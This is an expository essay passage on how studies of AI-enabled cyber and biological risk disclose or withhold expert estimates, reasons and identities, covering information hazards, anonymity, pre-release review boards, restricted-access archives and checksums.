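Cyber risk modellers have published a lot of detail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that specific numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which qualitative assessments can't do. It includes the experts' reasons, summaries of all nine models and one complete baseline model, which it describes as a working document open to scrutiny. The earlier malware pilot published individual answers, so readers can see that its experts split into two camps.

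This openness has already exposed errors in the nine-expert study. Lorenz and Fritz read its worksheets and found that reasons were missing and that the ransom question was ambiguous. They could not have found either problem from a table of medians.

Studies of biological risk usually disclose less. The Forecasting Research Institute's post about the laboratory trial of novices gives medians and some interquartile ranges for the forecasts, but omits respondents' names, individual estimates and reasons. The post doesn't attribute these omissions to information hazards, and a short summary would leave out many such details anyway.

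Williams explains that the organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk kept a question about biological risk out of the main tournament because of information hazards. They asked about catastrophes from engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey, where experts and superforecasters differed a hundredfold in their estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. Participants debated other questions during the tournament, so the organisers may have missed the arguments that would have explained this gap.

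Other researchers publish their conclusions but withhold the raw material. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), a study of whether language models could help people obtain dangerous pathogens, includes selected model responses but omits the detailed chat logs. Readers with "legitimate interests" may ask the researchers for more. This lets some outsiders check the work, but the researchers decide each request, so they choose who can check their own conclusions.

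*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could help people with limited training in biology match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks. It describes this main result as an attention hazard. The researchers published it because they thought hiding it would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back safeguards. They gave aggregate results and left out operational detail. Scale AI, a company involved in the study, adds that the team kept the test material confidential and protected participants' privacy. The team may have kept the material confidential because it was dangerous, to stop AI models from learning the answers in training, or both.

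GovAI's bioterrorism report is more open than most work in biology. Righetti published an estimate for every parameter and an online calculator where readers can substitute their own. A sceptic can therefore see which parameter matters most to their disagreement. But the parameters are broad, and the report's summary gives the reviewers' answers only as medians.

The two fields therefore differ mainly in how finely their published numbers divide the work and in whether the experts' reasons are published with them. This is probably because the cyber modellers took their steps from a public framework and wanted defenders to use the estimates to set priorities. A company can often fix a weakness in its network quickly, whereas developing a new vaccine or drug usually takes much longer. Still, attackers can also learn from the cyber paper which kinds of step gain most from AI.

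Peppin and colleagues complain that studies of AI and biological risk are often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Researchers may have left out some details out of caution and others through poor reporting. Readers can't tell which unless the researchers state what kind of material they withheld and why.

### Anonymity and its costs

Organisers may also withhold experts' names, even when the answers contain nothing dangerous. Anonymity during Delphi rounds reduces panellists' influence on each other, and keeping their names out of the published report lets them criticise their employer or field with less fear of the consequences.

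80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for its series *Anonymous answers*. It offered anonymity so that they would feel comfortable speaking candidly, since disagreements in the field can become contentious. One expert dismissed the idea that language models could widen access to dangerous biotechnology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Another thought AI had made an already frightening field much scarier. People might well put such views more politely if their colleagues and funders could see who held them.

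Readers learn only that the group included government policymakers, grantmakers, and researchers in universities and companies, all mid-career or later. The experts' numbers also change between the four parts of the series. This makes it harder to identify anyone by combining their answers, but readers also cannot check whether one person's views are consistent. For example, they cannot tell whether the experts who play down the risk from AI in one part also favour openness about hazardous information in another.

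Anonymity can also hide conflicts of interest. One of the experts wants the US government to pay for AI tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and another praises Anthropic's work on safety. Nothing suggests that either stands to gain, but readers can't check without knowing who the experts are. They have to rely on 80,000 Hours' assurance that the experts are trustworthy and established.

Reports of meetings have the same weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 experts and attributes most opinions to "several" or "many" participants. It discloses that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, paid for and helped organise the event. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers,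 draws partly on conversations with experts from its member companies. Although readers know which organisation was responsible in each case, they can't tell whether a particular finding came from people with a stake in it.

Some researchers name the people they consulted without saying who gave which answer. Righetti thanks 33 people for discussions and interviews, including Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent, who disagree about tacit knowledge. Readers can see that the report drew on both sides of that dispute.

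Names also show how small the field is. Righetti is an author of both the GovAI report and the paper on the laboratory trial, and three of the ten people on the trial's advisory board appear in GovAI's list. The two projects therefore aren't independent sources of opinion, though the overlap isn't evidence of bias. A list of names protects people less well on a panel of five, where colleagues may guess who gave an unusual answer.

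### Outside review before release

Researchers can ask other people to decide whether a result is safe to publish. Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing the laboratory trial and then authorised its release. The paper names the board's members. The trial's plans and analysis code are also public, so outsiders can check whether the researchers changed their main measure of success after seeing the results.

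The reviewers may have interests of their own, though. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one was the Frontier Model Forum. The trial tested AI developers' models, so the developers' industry body had a say in whether the results were published. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and report the board's decision to allow publication but not its reasoning.

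Review can also come too late. In 2011, a US government advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on bird flu, but one of the researchers had already presented the work at a conference. The dispute came to involve the American and Dutch governments and the World Health Organization. Lewis and colleagues argue that a public row over whether to release information draws attention to it and reveals to people with bad intentions which approaches experts fear most. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide information may conclude that it is valuable.

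Lewis and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider the hazards before they start. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, add that many biologists now post their papers online before journal review, so a journal's safety check may come after the paper is public. They suggest assessing the risks when researchers register their study plans.

Early review can't catch every hazard because, as Lewis and colleagues accept, some are impossible to predict. In an elicitation, reviewers can read the questions in advance but not the answers, and a harmless question may prompt an expert to describe something that shouldn't be public.

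### Sharing with selected readers

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested publishing the main findings, for transparency and democratic accountability, and sharing the sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. A public report with a restricted annex would do both. The Frontier Model Forum also calls for stronger information sharing among AI developers, governments and researchers.

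Analysts with access to detailed records can correct mistakes that a summary would hide. For instance, analysts from SecureBio and RAND corrected some of the laboratory trial's original records after studying participants' notebooks. However, both organisations had helped design or run the trial. Access may be easiest to get for people already on good terms with a project, and its harshest critics may not get any.

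The public also has to trust that the open summary fairly represents the restricted details. Someone with access who thinks the summary is misleading may be unable to publish the evidence.

Smith and Sandbrink describe how controlled access could work for hazardous data, code and laboratory methods. Researchers would deposit the material in a restricted archive and publish a description of it, so that others knew it existed and could cite it. Journal reviewers could see everything while assessing the paper, and later access would depend on the risk. Medical researchers already work this way with patients' records. One British database screens applicants, reviews their research plans and admits only genuine researchers with trustworthy funders.

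Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that such controls might obstruct useful research without stopping misuse. Scientists have criticised one genetic database for making access needlessly difficult. Judging applicants by their institution's record could also exclude capable people at less established institutions. For a panel on a threat pathway, the same few organisations might then supply both the experts and the people who check their answers.

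Outsiders can check some of the work without seeing the sensitive material. Some archives let them submit code that runs on the data and returns only the results. Researchers can also release a redacted version of the data, or simulated data that let others test the analysis. These options suit numbers better than written reasons, because an expert's explanation may make little sense without the sensitive parts.

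When researchers can't share a file, they can publish its checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who later gets access can recalculate the code to check whether the file has changed since the checksum was published. But a matching checksum doesn't show whether the experts understood the questions or had good reasons for their answers.
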